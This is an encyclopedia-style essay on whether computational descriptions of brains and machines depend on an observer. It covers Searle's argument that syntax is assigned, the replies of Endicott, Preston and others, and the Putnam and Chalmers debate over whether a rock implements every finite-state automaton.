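# Whether computational and mechanistic descriptions of minds depend on the observer

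## What it means for a description to depend on the observer

Cognitive scientists, engineers and philosophers often describe brains and machines as computing something, following an algorithm or working by a certain mechanism. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a description true. On one view, it states a fact about the system, much as a statement of its weight does. On another, it is true only relative to someone who interprets or uses the system in a certain way, and apart from that person the system has only physical properties. The dispute took its present shape in the late 1980s and early 1990s, in the work of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. It matters most for theories on which having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation. If what a system computes depends on the describer, then on those theories whether it has a mind seems to depend on the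 describer too, which hardly anyone wants to accept.

### Money, mass, chairs and hearts

In the usual terms, which are Searle's, a feature is observer-independent if it exists independently of us and observer-relative if it depends on us for its existence (Searle 2006, *Social Ontology*). An object's mass and the pull between the earth and the moon are observer-independent. A piece of paper's status as a twenty-dollar bill is observer-relative, because its physics and chemistry do not make it money, and it can be money only if people take it to be money.

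Searle's rough test for whether a feature depends on the observer is to ask whether it could have existed if there had never been any conscious agents. The moon would still pull on the earth, but nothing would be money. The test fails for minds themselves, because a headache could not exist without a conscious being, yet its hurting does not depend on anyone else classing it as a headache. Searle counts the thoughts of people who use money as observer-independent, as he must, because money's status depends on them. So anyone who explains minds by computation, and also holds that computation exists only relative to minds, risks circular reasoning.

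In his 1990 lecture *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle allows that people might find natural objects shaped like chairs and sit on them, but he holds that a thing functions as a chair only relative to agents who use it or regard it as one. The philosopher John Preston replies in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence* that plenty of chairs probably never get used but are still chairs because somebody designed them to be. Present use determines what an object is only if the object was found, like an old tree trunk that serves as a table. Preston therefore thinks "observer-relative" is a bad name, since very little becomes true of a thing because someone is looking at it, and his cases depend on something a person once did. That seems right, but the name has stuck, and "observer" in this debate covers users, designers and interpreters, whether or not they are still alive.

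Tools also depend less on people than money does. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, sets out Searle's own contrast. A banknote works only as long as people accept it, whereas a screwdriver turns screws because of its physical make-up, and no agreement could make a sponge do the same. But being able to turn screws does not make an object a screwdriver, since a coin, as Searle remarks, can also turn them. Much of the later dispute is over whether a computer is more like the banknote or the screwdriver, or like neither.

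People easily misunderstand one another about the heart. In 1990 Searle gave "hearts pump blood" as a model example of an observer-independent fact. In 2006 he wrote that the heart's *function* is to pump blood only because we value life and survival; if we cared above all about glorifying God with a thumping noise, its function would be to thump. The two statements are compatible because pumping is something the heart causes, while a function, for Searle, is a cause that serves a purpose, and he finds no purposes in nature except those of conscious beings. He admits that many people disagree with him about functions. Preston, for example, counts the evolved functions of organs as belonging to the organisms themselves.

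### Observer-relative claims can be true or false

Observer-relative claims can still be objectively true or false. The Bank of England announced in *Only 1 week left to use your paper £20 and £50 banknotes* (2022) that those notes would stop being legal tender after 30 September 2022. A paper £20 note in a drawer did not physically change in any relevant way that night, but the claim that it was legal tender was true on 29 September and false on 2 October, however sincerely someone made it.

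Searle handles such cases by distinguishing two senses of "objective". A claim is epistemically objective if people can settle it without appealing to anyone's tastes. The claim that Rembrandt was born in 1606 meets this test, but the claim that he was a better painter than Rubens does not. A thing is ontologically objective if it exists regardless of what anyone thinks or feels, which is true of mountains but not of pains. Facts about money are epistemically objective even though they depend partly on human attitudes.

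Preston adds that two states could assign different values to the same design of paper, so that the same slip was both a one-dollar bill and a five-pound note. Both descriptions would be correct, and neither would depend on the shopper's choice. So a proof that computation is observer-relative would not show that computers only appear to compute, or that any description of what they compute is as good as any other.

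### Labels, groupings and the choice of what to explain

Someone who describes a circuit or a brain contributes several things to the description, and some of these could give more reason than others to doubt that it states a fact.

*Labels* are names for states that the describer has already told apart. Engineers call one voltage in a circuit 0 and another 1, but Preston notes that they could have used any other consistent assignment. If they swap the names, the circuit works as before. The sentence "the output is 1" may change from true to false, but only because its meaning has changed, as the meaning of "it is 20 degrees outside" does when the speaker switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Preston draws the stronger conclusion that a device is a digital computer only because someone once made such an assignment, which would put "this is a computer" in the same class as "this is legal tender".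 Even if he is right about what makes something a computer, the circuit's behavior does not depend on the names.

*Grouping* means deciding which physical states count as the same state, and where the system begins and ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we group T and T+2 as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, like a simple circuit that alternates between two states. The problem is the grouping, not the labels. The rock has nothing in common at T and T+2 that it lacks at T+1, so it returns to an earlier state at T+2 only because someone chose to group those two temperatures together.

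In *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, White concludes that a science can need a privileged set of concepts without needing an observer. White's example is statistical mechanics, the physics of large collections of particles. Physicists choose to describe a gas by its pressure, temperature and volume, which lumps together vast numbers of molecular arrangements. Yet an ice cube, which the same physics covers, melts whether or not anybody knows anything about it.

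The ice cube and the rock differ, then, in whether something in the system favours the grouping. Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini propose a criterion for this in *Introductory Remarks on the Physical Signature of Computation*, on The Brains Blog. Physical states may count as one computational state only if each carries exactly the same information about the course of the computation as the computational state does. The rock fails this test because someone who knows that it is at T+2 can tell that it has reached the *second* 0 in the sequence, but someone who knows only that its computational state is "0" cannot.

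The describer also *chooses what to explain*. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise. A physiologist may ask how it pumps blood, and a physician may ask why it sounds as it does. Their answers will cite partly different features of the heart, but the two answers do not compete, and the physician's interest in the noise does not cause it. Choosing a question selects some facts, but this alone does not make any fact depend on the person who chose. Choosing a question may also involve choosing how to group things, in which case the worry about grouping applies again.

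### Three senses of "intrinsic"

Searle's preferred way of putting his claim about computation is that it is not "intrinsic" to physics. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, complains of an "exasperating proliferation" of meanings for that word and finds three in Searle:

- (a) lower-level properties determine the property;
- (b) a particular vocabulary, such as that of physics, suffices to define the property;
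- (c) the property is real, as opposed to "as if" or observer-relative.

A description can meet (a) without meeting (b). Being money fails (a): a genuine banknote and a perfect forgery could match atom for atom, so the physical properties of the paper do not determine whether it is money. Pumping meets (a), because anything built exactly like a heart, in exactly the same surroundings, would pump. But pumping very likely fails (b), though nobody infers from this that hearts only seem to pump. Pumps can be made of muscle, steel or plastic, and no formula about particles picks out just the pumps.

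The step from (b) to (c), from "physics has no term for this" to "this is in the eye of the beholder", is therefore doubtful. Preston makes the same objection and adds that waterfowl flew south in V-formations long before humans or the letter V existed. A description can also depend on something outside the thing described without depending on an observer. The moon is a satellite only because it orbits a planet, and a planet is not an observer. "Observer-independent" is the safer term because it covers only the sense in dispute.

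### Automata and implementation

*Syntax* is the form of symbols and the rules for combining and changing them based only on their form. *Semantics* is what the symbols mean. A clerk can add a column of numbers by following rules about the shapes of the numerals. The fact that the numbers record somebody's debts is part of their semantics.

The simplest abstract machine that works by such rules is a *finite-state automaton*, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of inputs, and a rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. A turnstile that charges two coins is an example.

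| Current state | After a coin | After a push |
|---|---|---|
| Locked | Half-paid | Locked |
| Half-paid | Open | Half-paid |
| Open | Open | Locked |

The table doesn't mention springs or wiring. Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, says that the states of a machine that tells odd from even counts are entirely relational in nature. On the same approach, a thing is in Half-paid if it has three possible properties P, Q and R, it now has Q, and coins and pushes change its properties as follows. A coin takes it from P to Q and from Q to R, and leaves it in R if it is already there. A push takes it from R to P, and leaves it in P or Q if it is already in one of them. Q may be the position of a gear in one turnstile and a charge on a capacitor in another. Block calls the properties that fill these roles *realisations*.

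*Implementation* is the relation between a physical system and an abstract computation that the system carries out. One of the earliest accounts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Putnam, requires only a *mapping*, a rule that pairs physical states with the automaton's states. Whenever the table gives a step from one state to another, the system must go from a physical state paired with the first to one paired with the second. A real turnstile has far more than three physical states, since its temperature and dustiness can vary by any amount. Anyone who applies the account therefore has to select or group physical states before pairing them with the automaton's states.

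Implementation is also different from simulation. A program can model a river, and it does not follow that the river runs a program.

### Functionalism and physicalism

*Functionalism* extends this treatment of states to the mind. In Block's formulation, mental states consist in their causal relations to one another, to sensory inputs and to behaviour. Pain, for example, is roughly whatever state is typically caused by injury and typically causes distress and attempts to get away. This view is called *causal-role functionalism*. *Computational functionalism* is the more specific view that having a mind, or being conscious, consists in implementing the right computation.

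Putnam's machine functionalism of the 1960s is the classic version. *The nature of mental states* (Putnam 1975, first published in 1967) proposes that pain is a functional state of a whole organism. Putnam models the organism as a probabilistic automaton, whose table, unlike the turnstile's, gives probabilities for the next state and the motor outputs. His main reason is that very different physical states can realise the same mental state, which philosophers now call *multiple realisability*. If pain were a physical-chemical state of the brain, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to share that state when in pain, and no creature incapable of pain could have it. The brain-state theory makes the same claim about every other psychological state, so it fails if even one, such as hunger, has different physical correlates in a mammal and an octopus.

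Putnam saw that one organism realises many automata at once, so he spoke of a system's organisation only relative to a "Description", a true statement that the system has certain states related as in a certain table. He even remarked that everything is a probabilistic automaton under some Description. This does not by itself make pain observer-relative, because his hypothesis requires that a creature have at least one Description of the right kind, and whether it has one depends on which statements are true of it, whoever makes them. A problem arises if true Descriptions are so plentiful that a bucket of water also has one of the right kind.

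Putnam also had some difficulty with boundaries. To avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing that feels pain, he added the condition that nothing capable of pain can be divided into parts that each have the kind of Description required for pain.

*Physicalism* is the view that everything mental is physical, or that the physical facts determine it. *Type* physicalism identifies each kind of mental state with a kind of physical state, and multiple realisability is evidence against it. *Token* physicalism is the weaker view that each particular mental state, such as a pain, is some physical state, which could differ between an octopus and a mammal. Most functionalists accept a modest physicalism of this kind, but functionalism does not entail it. Putnam and Block point out that a system with an immaterial soul could satisfy the table, provided the soul's states followed the table's transitions.

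### The two questions

The question is whether it is a fact about a system that it computes, or works by a certain mechanism, or whether this is true only relative to someone describing it. The organisers of a symposium on Searle's claim, held by AISB, a British society for AI research, raised part of this question when they asked whether people discover syntactic properties or assign them. They also asked whether observer-relativity comes in degrees, and whether the answer might depend on what is doing the computing, in which case it could differ between a laptop and a brain.

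Whether descriptions depend on the observer affects what it means for a machine to be wrong about itself. Suppose a turnstile has a lamp to show that the gate is open, and a wiring fault lights the lamp while the gate is locked. An attendant will say that the turnstile is showing the wrong state, which requires that the turnstile be in one state and the lamp mean another. The gate is locked regardless of any observer, but the lamp seems to mean "open" because whoever installed it gave it that meaning. If every report a machine gives on itself gets its meaning in that way, a machine can be wrong about itself only relative to somebody who reads the report. A functionalist who thinks that people are machines of the same general sort will then have to explain why the same is not true of people.

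## Searle's argument that computation is assigned to physical systems

Searle gave the best-known argument that computation depends on an observer in his 1990 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association. Endicott notes that Searle reprinted it almost verbatim as a chapter of *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Searle's target is *cognitivism*, the view that the brain is a digital computer. He distinguishes this view from the claim that having a mind is nothing more than having a program, which he thinks he refuted in 1980. A cognitivist need not accept that claim, and many hold only that the brain works by computing over something like sentences in the head. Searle also distinguishes cognitivism from the claim that a computer could simulate the brain's operations, which he accepts as trivially true, since a computer can also simulate the weather or the New York stock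 market.

### The argument step by step

Searle ends the address with a numbered summary, and its core comes to four steps:

1. The standard textbook definition treats computation as the manipulation of symbols, so it defines computation by syntax.
2. Physical features do not define "symbol" or "same symbol", although every particular symbol is a physical thing.
3. So people do not discover computation in a physical system. They assign it, by using, programming or interpreting the system in a certain way.
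4. So nobody could discover that the brain is intrinsically a digital computer, although anyone could give it a computational interpretation.

Searle thinks the sentence "the brain is a digital computer" has no clear sense, rather than being false. He compares asking whether the brain is a digital computer to asking whether it is an abacus or a book.

For step 1, Searle starts from the mathematician Alan Turing's abstract machine, which follows a program to rewrite 0s and 1s on a tape and shift the tape one square at a time. A home computer contains no numerals and usually no tape, so to tell whether an object is a computer, one has to look for something that could serve as 0s and 1s. A great many things could, and Searle cites Block's logic gates built from cats, mice and cheese, and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn's pigeons, trained to peck as a Turing machine.

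Cognitivists welcome the variety of materials that computers can be made from, and compare it to the way carburettors can be brass or steel. Searle rejects the comparison. A thing is a carburettor because of a physical effect it produces, which is why no one proposes making one out of pigeons. On his reading of the definition, a thing is a computer because someone can assign 0s and 1s to it, and its physics matters only so far as it allows that assignment and the right transitions between states. But these physical requirements are demanding. Pigeons that peck at random, or that happen to peck correctly once, would not meet them. Each peck has to depend on earlier pecks as the program requires, and whether it does is a physical fact about the pigeons, though a rather abstract one.

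Searle admits that nature contains such patterns, and that someone might find events in his brain that match, step for step, the running of vi, the text editor on his computer. But he denies that this would be finding a computation, because for him a process *functions* as a computation only if some agent interprets it as one. He and a cognitivist could agree about every pattern in the brain and still disagree about whether computing requires anything more than the right pattern.

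### How it differs from the Chinese Room

In his Chinese Room argument of 1980, Searle imagines carrying out the steps of a program for understanding Chinese without understanding any Chinese himself. He infers that following a program's syntax is not enough to give anyone its semantics. Searle assumed then that the syntax was really there. In 1990 he withdrew this assumption and remarked that he should have seen the point ten years earlier. As Preston points out, the Chinese Room, if it works, shows that computation is not sufficient for a mind, while the later argument is meant to show that it cannot be necessary either.

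The Chinese Room argument survives the withdrawal because the computer in it is a person. Searle thinks that someone who consciously follows rules really does have a program level, since their grasp of the rules helps cause their behaviour. He thinks syntax depends on an outside observer only in machines and in unconscious brain processes.

### The wall that runs WordStar

The most quoted passage in the address concerns a wall. If computing requires only that someone could assign the right symbols, Searle argues, then for any program some sufficiently complex object has a description under which it implements that program. The wall behind him is running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same formal structure as WordStar. A big enough wall runs every program, including any that the brain runs. (Putnam had published a proof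 of a similar claim in 1988.)

Searle expected that a better definition of computation could exclude the wall. It might require causal relations among the program's states, or a mechanism that people can program and control. In 1992 he added that the causal structure must support counterfactuals about what the system would have done if its input or state had been different. He thought none of this would help the cognitivist, because the deeper problem is that syntax is observer-relative, and a stricter definition only reduces the number of things to which an observer may assign it. Many readers nevertheless take the wall example to be the argument itself. *Searle's Argument*, a teaching page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, derives the observer-relativity of syntax from the premise that if many things can realise a computation, then everything can.

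Endicott similarly asks us to consider a physical system whose parts are disposed to interact causally, rather than a momentary slice of the wall in isolation. He also reports a referee's suggestion that a system may have the *capacity* to implement many programs, because its states match their transitions, while it actually implements only the program whose physical store interacts causally with the device. Searle could accept both points and repeat that they concern how many things compute, whereas he asked what makes any of them compute.

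His concession weakens his argument more than he admits, though. He writes that if we count anything to which we can assign a syntax as a computer, we cannot then suppose that whether the brain is a computer is a factual question. That is correct, but a cognitivist who has tightened the definition no longer counts all such things as computers. On Endicott's definition, a system is a genuine computational device when its causal structure is isomorphic to the formal structure of the computation, meaning that the two match part for part and relation for relation. This definition does not refer to observers. Searle does consider an opponent who drops talk of symbols and speaks only of discrete states and the transitions between them. He replies that a physical state is a computational state only relative to an assigned role, function or interpretation. But that is the conclusion he set out to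 prove, and he gives no new reason for it.

The wall implements one program under one description and a different program under another, which may also seem to show that computation is observer-relative. White thinks explanations in general are sensitive to descriptions in this way, and recalls an example of Aristotle's. A doctor who builds a house does so as a housebuilder, not as a doctor, even if the same person is both. The word "implements" is sensitive to descriptions in the same way, and this can be explained without mentioning anyone who observes the wall.

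### Hearts, genes and symbols

Step 3 follows from step 2 only if we also assume that whatever physics leaves undefined depends on an observer. Hearts count against that assumption, since Searle agrees that they really do pump. Endicott objects that the natural sciences recognise many types of thing that different materials can realise and that are not observer-relative. Schroeder, in *Autonomy of Computation and Observer-Dependence*, a paper for the 2014 AISB symposium, adds that natural selection is not part of physics either, yet it needs no human involvement.

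Searle might answer that pumping is at least a physical effect, like mixing fuel with air, whereas being a symbol is not, but genes make this answer hard to defend. White follows Endicott in treating DNA processing as syntactic. The bases in a coding stretch of DNA form groups of three, and each group stands for an amino acid, one of the units from which cells build proteins. White says that nothing inherent in a group makes it stand for one amino acid rather than another. The genetic code is therefore as arbitrary as an engineer's decision to call five volts 1, but nobody decided on it. It arose by some accident and persisted because standard machinery makes it easier to produce viable genetic variants. Searle could insist that only chemistry is going on and that "code" is the biologist's interpretation, but he would then have to explain why "pump" is not the physiologist's interpretation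 of a contracting muscle.

The genetic code also bears on Preston's view that a device is a computer only because someone once assigned 0s and 1s to its states. He argues that in the natural sciences, no property of a system depends on such an assignment. That may be true, but the genetic code is an arbitrary correspondence that affects what happens even though no person set it up. Preston requires a person because, without an assignment, we would have no conception of what our devices were doing and no way to recognise it as computation. But the devices might still be computing even if we couldn't recognise it.

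In *Models, maps and metaphors*, from the same symposium, Erden defends Searle more boldly by drawing on Immanuel Kant, who held that we know things only as they appear to us, not as they are in themselves. On this view, Endicott cannot point to systems that exist apart from our interpretation, because recognising something *as* a system already takes an interpreter. Even bees pollinating flowers form a system only from some point of view. This protects the claim that computation is observer-relative, but if Erden is right, pollination, the colour of gold and the pumping of the heart are observer-relative too, and Searle loses the distinction he needs between hearts and computers.

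### Whether functions could supply the missing fact

Another way to resist Searle is to look for some fact, other than a causal match, that separates real computing from behaviour that merely fits a program. Bolender's *Real Algorithms* begins with a stone rolling down a mountain. The stone's descent agrees with some step-by-step procedure that ends at the bottom, but the stone is not following it. Bolender proposes that a process follows an algorithm if it agrees with the algorithm and also has the function of producing the algorithm's end state. The heart would then follow an algorithm for pumping blood but not one for making thumping sounds, because only pumping is its function.

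Searle had already argued against this approach on the grounds that functions depend on what we value. The standard reply is that functions come from natural selection. On this view, the heart's function is to pump because pumping helped creatures with hearts flourish. Bolender considers a counterexample from the philosopher Mark Bedau. Some clay crystals have a structure that dams streams into shallow pools. In the dry season the pools evaporate, and the wind carries the clay dust to other streams, where new crystals with the same structure form. The structure spreads because it dams streams, so it meets the conditions for selection, yet it seems odd to say that damming streams is its function. Bedau infers that a function must be good for something. Bolender agrees. He thinks nature contains no values of its own, so he concludes that it contains no functions in the ordinary sense either.

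This need not trouble a cognitivist much. If the ordinary word "function" implies a value, the cognitivist can use another word for effects that explain why a structure has spread, and accept that some clay has such effects. Whatever anyone values, the pumping of hearts helps to explain why there are hearts, and their thumping does not. It is harder to say whether facts of this kind are enough to make a brain process a computation, and Bolender himself holds that the symbols would also need meanings.

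### Who reads the symbols in the brain?

An ordinary computer has a user who can interpret its states. Searle argues that people who call the brain a computer tacitly assume that it too has a user inside it, a *homunculus* or little man. For example, the vision scientist David Marr described seeing as a process that turns a two-dimensional array on the retina into a three-dimensional description of the world, and Searle asks who reads that description.

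His question leads to a regress. Suppose that a process is a computation only if some mind interprets it, and that Anna's mind consists in her brain's computing. Then some mind must interpret what happens in Anna's brain. If the interpreter is another mind that consists in computing, it needs its own interpreter, and so on forever. If the interpreter is Anna's own mind, it must already exist to do the interpreting that is supposed to create it. The regress can stop only at a mind whose interpreting does not consist in computing, and then computing is not what makes something a mind.

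This reasoning is valid, and it answers a complaint by the philosopher Jack Copeland, whom Erden quotes. Copeland found it "hardly interesting" that the brain, if it is a computer, is one only in the sense in which all other computers are. But other computers have users who are not part of them, and on Searle's premise that computing needs an interpreter, the computational theory of mind needs a user that it cannot supply. The argument depends on that premise, which is also the starting point of Alexander Lerchner's 2026 argument that computation presupposes a conscious "mapmaker". The regress does not support the premise, because someone already convinced that minds are computational will take the regress as a reason to reject it.

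Endicott adds that the premise is easy to confuse with a weaker one, that mental symbols require a mind because mental states cannot exist outside one. The weaker premise may be true, but Searle's argument requires the mind to *interpret* its symbols as well as have them.

In 1978, the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a way to "discharge" the homunculus, which Searle explains with a computer that multiplies six by eight. At the top level, we imagine a homunculus, or little man, who can multiply. He relies on simpler ones who can add but not multiply, and below them are others who can only convert numbers to binary. Those at the bottom can only swap a 0 for a 1, and a simple two-state circuit can do that, so no intelligence is left to explain.

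Searle replies that the circuit at the bottom still only goes from one voltage to another, and that someone must count the voltages as 0 and 1. He says in his summary that Dennett's discharge argument addresses a different question, and he is right about that. Dennett shows how a system can do something clever without having a clever part, which corrects the old mistake of explaining sight by an inner spectator, but he does not show what makes a voltage a 0. The circuit probably does not need anyone to settle this, though, because when one circuit switches, the next responds to its voltage whatever anybody calls it. If "0" means only a state with a certain place in this pattern of responses, no observer is needed. If it means a sign that stands for the number zero, something must give it that meaning, but that is a problem of semantics, which Searle said was not the problem he was raising.

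Schroeder reaches a similar diagnosis, although he agrees with Searle that Dennett's reply fails. His example is the string 100, which is four in binary and a hundred in decimal. Nothing in a Turing machine combines the three digits into either number, so a person has to do it. Schroeder considers this the old problem of meaning, and he thinks a further component could in principle combine the digits without human help.

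Searle also argues from a concession he attributes to his opponents, that the machine does not really multiply and that only the manipulation of 0s and 1s at the bottom level is real. He reasons that if the higher levels depend on the observer, the bottom one must too. Endicott replies that cognitivists make no such concession. They usually hold that the higher levels are fully real and *supervene* on the lower ones, which means that nothing can change at a higher level without some change below. Dennett is an exception, since he thinks that computational patterns are partly indeterminate. Endicott quotes the philosopher John Haugeland, whom Searle also cites, as holding that the machine we care about may be several levels above the hardware and have nothing to do with bits. In *The Explanation of Cognition* (1997), Searle still described his opponents as believing that only the bottom level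 is real.

### Whether syntax can cause anything

Searle also objects that programs cannot explain thought, because syntax has no causal powers of its own. He argues that the 0s and 1s exist only for an observer, so whatever happens in the machine happens because of its physics. By contrast, when Searle drives in Britain, he follows the rule "drive on the left". The rule "keep the steering wheel nearest the centre line" would predict the same driving, given how British cars are built, but he is not following it. In his view, the content of the rule he follows helps to cause what he does, whereas a machine only behaves *as if* it were following a rule.

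As Endicott points out, this objection depends on the earlier argument. Searle denies that syntax has causal powers because he thinks it exists only relative to an observer, so anyone who rejects that view has no reason yet to accept the objection.

Searle also argues that a running program has no causal powers beyond those of the material that implements it. *Cognitivism and Explanatory Relativity* (1998), which defends cognitivism against his charge of incoherence, observes that he likewise attributes the causal powers of liquidity and hardness to the underlying particles, yet does not regard these properties as idle. The paper questions whether he can consistently hold both views. If he can, syntax may be just as respectable as liquidity; otherwise, the difficulty is not specific to computers.

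The same paper identifies a real, related problem. If we know exactly how the chemicals in a sleeping pill act on the nervous system, calling the pill sleep-inducing does not improve our understanding of how it works. Similarly, if being a certain symbol is just a matter of having certain causes and effects, citing the symbol may not explain those effects. The paper therefore locates the causal power of syntax in structural features of the brain that investigators can identify independently of their effects.

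Searle acknowledges that people explain what computers do by citing their programs. For example, a key has a certain effect because the machine is running the text editor vi and not emacs. He thinks that such an explanation refers indirectly to the programmers' intentions, much as we might explain why a novel opens with a remark about happy families by saying that it is *Anna Karenina* and not *The Brothers Karamazov*. The programmers' intentions do explain how vi came to be the way it is. But the key has its effect because of the machine's current state, and it would have had a different effect if the machine had been in the state that emacs puts it in. Both claims would be true even if everyone had forgotten who wrote vi and why.

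Searle's examples from science also support his argument less than he supposes. He cites a classic 1959 study of the frog's visual system and remarks that nobody thinks the researchers should have gone on to look for the frog's program. Yet the passage he quotes describes a nerve fibre that fires when an edge moves into its receptive field and stops there, whatever the shape of the object. Like a computational description, this account describes how an output depends on an input and leaves out the chemistry.

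Searle's remaining point is that the brain does not process information. He considers this in some ways the central issue, but according to Endicott it also depends on observer-relativity. Searle compares a person who sees a car with a computer model of vision, which might print "There is a car coming toward me". Particular biological processes cause the person's conscious experience, while the model produces symbols for somebody to read. In 1997 he added the example of a falling stone. The distance it falls is half the acceleration due to gravity times the square of the time, so one could say that the stone computes this function as it falls. Cognitive scientists reply that the function merely describes the stone, which contains no representations and so does not carry out the computation. Searle accepts the distinction, but asks what fact about the pattern of light on a retina makes it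 information, when nothing about the stone makes it information.

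## Whether every object implements every computation

Searle said that his wall was running WordStar, but he did not say which molecular movements matched which steps of the program. Putnam had been more specific in an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), where he offered a proof that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton. Philosophers call such arguments *triviality arguments*, because if nearly everything computes nearly everything, saying that a brain carries out a certain computation tells us almost nothing about the brain. Computational functionalists would also have to accept that a rock has a mind.

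### The simple mapping account

The proof relies on the early mapping account of implementation described above, which Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, calls the *simple mapping account*. Stated exactly, for an automaton without inputs, it comes to this:

> A physical system implements an automaton during a period if there is a mapping *f* from the system's physical states to the automaton's states such that, whenever the system goes from a state *p* to a next state *q* during the period, the automaton's table has a step from *f*(*p*) to *f*(*q*).

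The mapping can pair many physical states with one state of the automaton, but no physical state with more than one. As with Putnam's Descriptions, it only has to exist. Sprevak (2012) remarks in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation* that this makes implementation purely objective. Observers become relevant only if suitable mappings exist for everything, since it may then seem that only somebody's choice could single one out.

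### Putnam's proof

Chalmers (1996) quotes the construction at length in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. It uses a rock from 12:00 to 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. In seven steps, the automaton should go through ABABABA.

A *maximal state* of the rock is its complete physical condition at an instant, down to the last particle. Putnam collects all the maximal states that the rock passes through in the first minute and calls the collection s1. He does the same for the other six minutes, which gives s2 to s7. He then forms two larger groups:

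- a = s1 or s3 or s5 or s7
- b = s2 or s4 or s6

Finally, he maps a to A and b to B.

| Minute beginning | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock's state | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 | s5 | s6 | s7 |
| Group | a | b | a | b | a | b | a |
| Automaton's state | A | B | A | B | A | B | A |

At 12:01 the rock goes from s1 to s2, and so from a to b, which matches the step from A to B. At 12:02 it goes from s2 to s3, and so from b back to a. All six transitions in the run match the automaton's table, so on the simple mapping account the rock implements the automaton. The same method works for any automaton without inputs. Someone can list the state the automaton would be in during each interval, then group the rock's intervals to match.

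Putnam relies on two physical principles. The first, the Principle of Noncyclical Behavior, says that an ordinary system is in different maximal states at different times. Without it, the rock might return at 12:01 to the maximal state it was in at 12:00. That state would then belong to both a and b, and *f* would have to give it two values. Putnam argues that the principle holds because ordinary objects are open to their surroundings and receive electromagnetic and gravitational signals from some natural clock. Chalmers thinks that signals from several sources might sometimes cancel out, but he accepts the principle because a proof about every noncyclic object would be troubling enough. Putnam uses the second, the Principle of Physical Continuity, to argue that being in a *causes* the rock to go into b.

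The proof also assumes that any collection of maximal states counts as a physical state. The earlier objection to grouping the temperatures of a warming rock can be raised here too, but it is hard to say which groupings are legitimate. Sprevak points out that a rock's net thermal energy is a legitimate physical state even though it covers many unconnected microscopic arrangements, and that an ordinary PC's states similarly cover electrical signals in different components. Chalmers doubts that anyone can draw an objective line between natural and unnatural states that would exclude the proof's groupings, so he looks for the mistake elsewhere.

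### What the rock would have done

Chalmers thinks the mistake is about what it takes to implement a transition. In his view, a system implements "A leads to B" only if it *would* go into b whenever it was in a, however it got there. It isn't enough that b happened to follow a on each occasion between 12:00 and 12:07.

The rock fails this requirement in two ways. First, its transitions are not reliable. If one more photon had struck it at 12:03, it might have gone into a condition that belongs to neither group. Putnam argues that an omniscient being who knew that the rock was in a, and knew the outside influences on it then and afterwards, could work out that it would go into b. Chalmers objects to including the later influences. Someone who knew every coming gust of wind could work out where a falling leaf will land, but the leaf's present position does not determine where it will land.

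Second, an automaton's table also covers cases that do not arise. A device with ten on-off elements and no inputs has 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. Its table gives a next state for each, which makes 1,024 conditions. A run of ten steps shows at most ten of these. Putnam's method would match those and leave the rest undefined. In Chalmers's terms, the rock matches a *trace* of the automaton, the series of states it goes through on one run, and many different automata can share a trace.

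According to Sprevak, philosophers at the time generally took such considerations to refute the triviality arguments. But Chalmers goes on to show that an object can meet both requirements quite easily. It needs a *clock*, which is a part that reliably passes through a series of different states, and a *dial*, which is a part that stays in whatever position it has been put. Suppose the automaton's table has four steps: A to B, B to A, C to D and D to C. We can pair the object's states with it as follows:

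| | Clock at 1, 3, 5 ... | Clock at 2, 4, 6 ... |
|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | D |

If the dial stays at 1, the object goes through ABAB, and if the dial had been at 2, the object would have gone through CDCD. All four transitions are reliable, including the two that never occur. The same method works for the ten-element device, provided the dial has enough positions and we treat each of the device's 1,024 states as undivided. Chalmers suggests that radioactive decay might serve as a clock and marks on a rock as a dial, so most objects probably contain both. Counterfactual requirements therefore do not defeat the triviality argument by themselves.

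Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are unsuitable for describing a mind. Each state has only one successor, so the whole table is just a set of chains that end in loops. With inputs, a state can have more than one successor. When the turnstile described earlier is Locked, a coin makes it Half-paid but a push leaves it Locked. A clock moves to the same next state whatever anyone does, and we cannot pair that one state with both Half-paid and Locked.

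A record of the inputs gets round this too. Imagine a notepad on which a mark appears for every coin and every push, in order. Pair the blank pad with Locked, "coin" with Half-paid, "coin, coin" with Open, "coin, coin, push" with Locked, and so on for every possible list. All the turnstile's transitions now hold, including those for coins that nobody inserted. (The turnstile's table mentions no outputs. If it did, the pad would have to produce them.)

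Chalmers proves that any object with a dial, a record of its inputs and the right outputs for every series of inputs implements *every* automaton with those inputs and outputs. For example, a device that outputs zero whatever number it receives would, with a dial and a record added, also implement an automaton that tests whether each number is prime and then outputs zero in either case. Chalmers calls this counterintuitive but thinks we have to accept it. On this account, a rock no longer has a mind, because it doesn't behave in the right way. But Putnam also charged that functionalism collapses into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways, and that charge nearly succeeds.

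### States with many parts

Chalmers's remedy is a different kind of automaton, the *combinatorial-state automaton*, in which a state is a list of values, one for each of several parts. Its table specifies how each part's next value depends on the current values of the parts and on any inputs. To implement one, a physical system must have a separate region for each part.

This greatly reduces the describer's freedom with the ten-element device. We may assign any physical states we like to each of the 1,024 states if we treat them as undivided, but if we treat them as combinations, we may only divide the states of each region into "on" and "off". This gives twenty groups, and the same twenty have to produce the right result in all 1,024 combinations. Suppose that, in the table, the first element switches on only if the second and third are both on. Then the first region must actually respond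 to the other two, whatever the remaining seven are doing. A clock and a dial do not meet this requirement, and Searle's wall almost certainly does not either.

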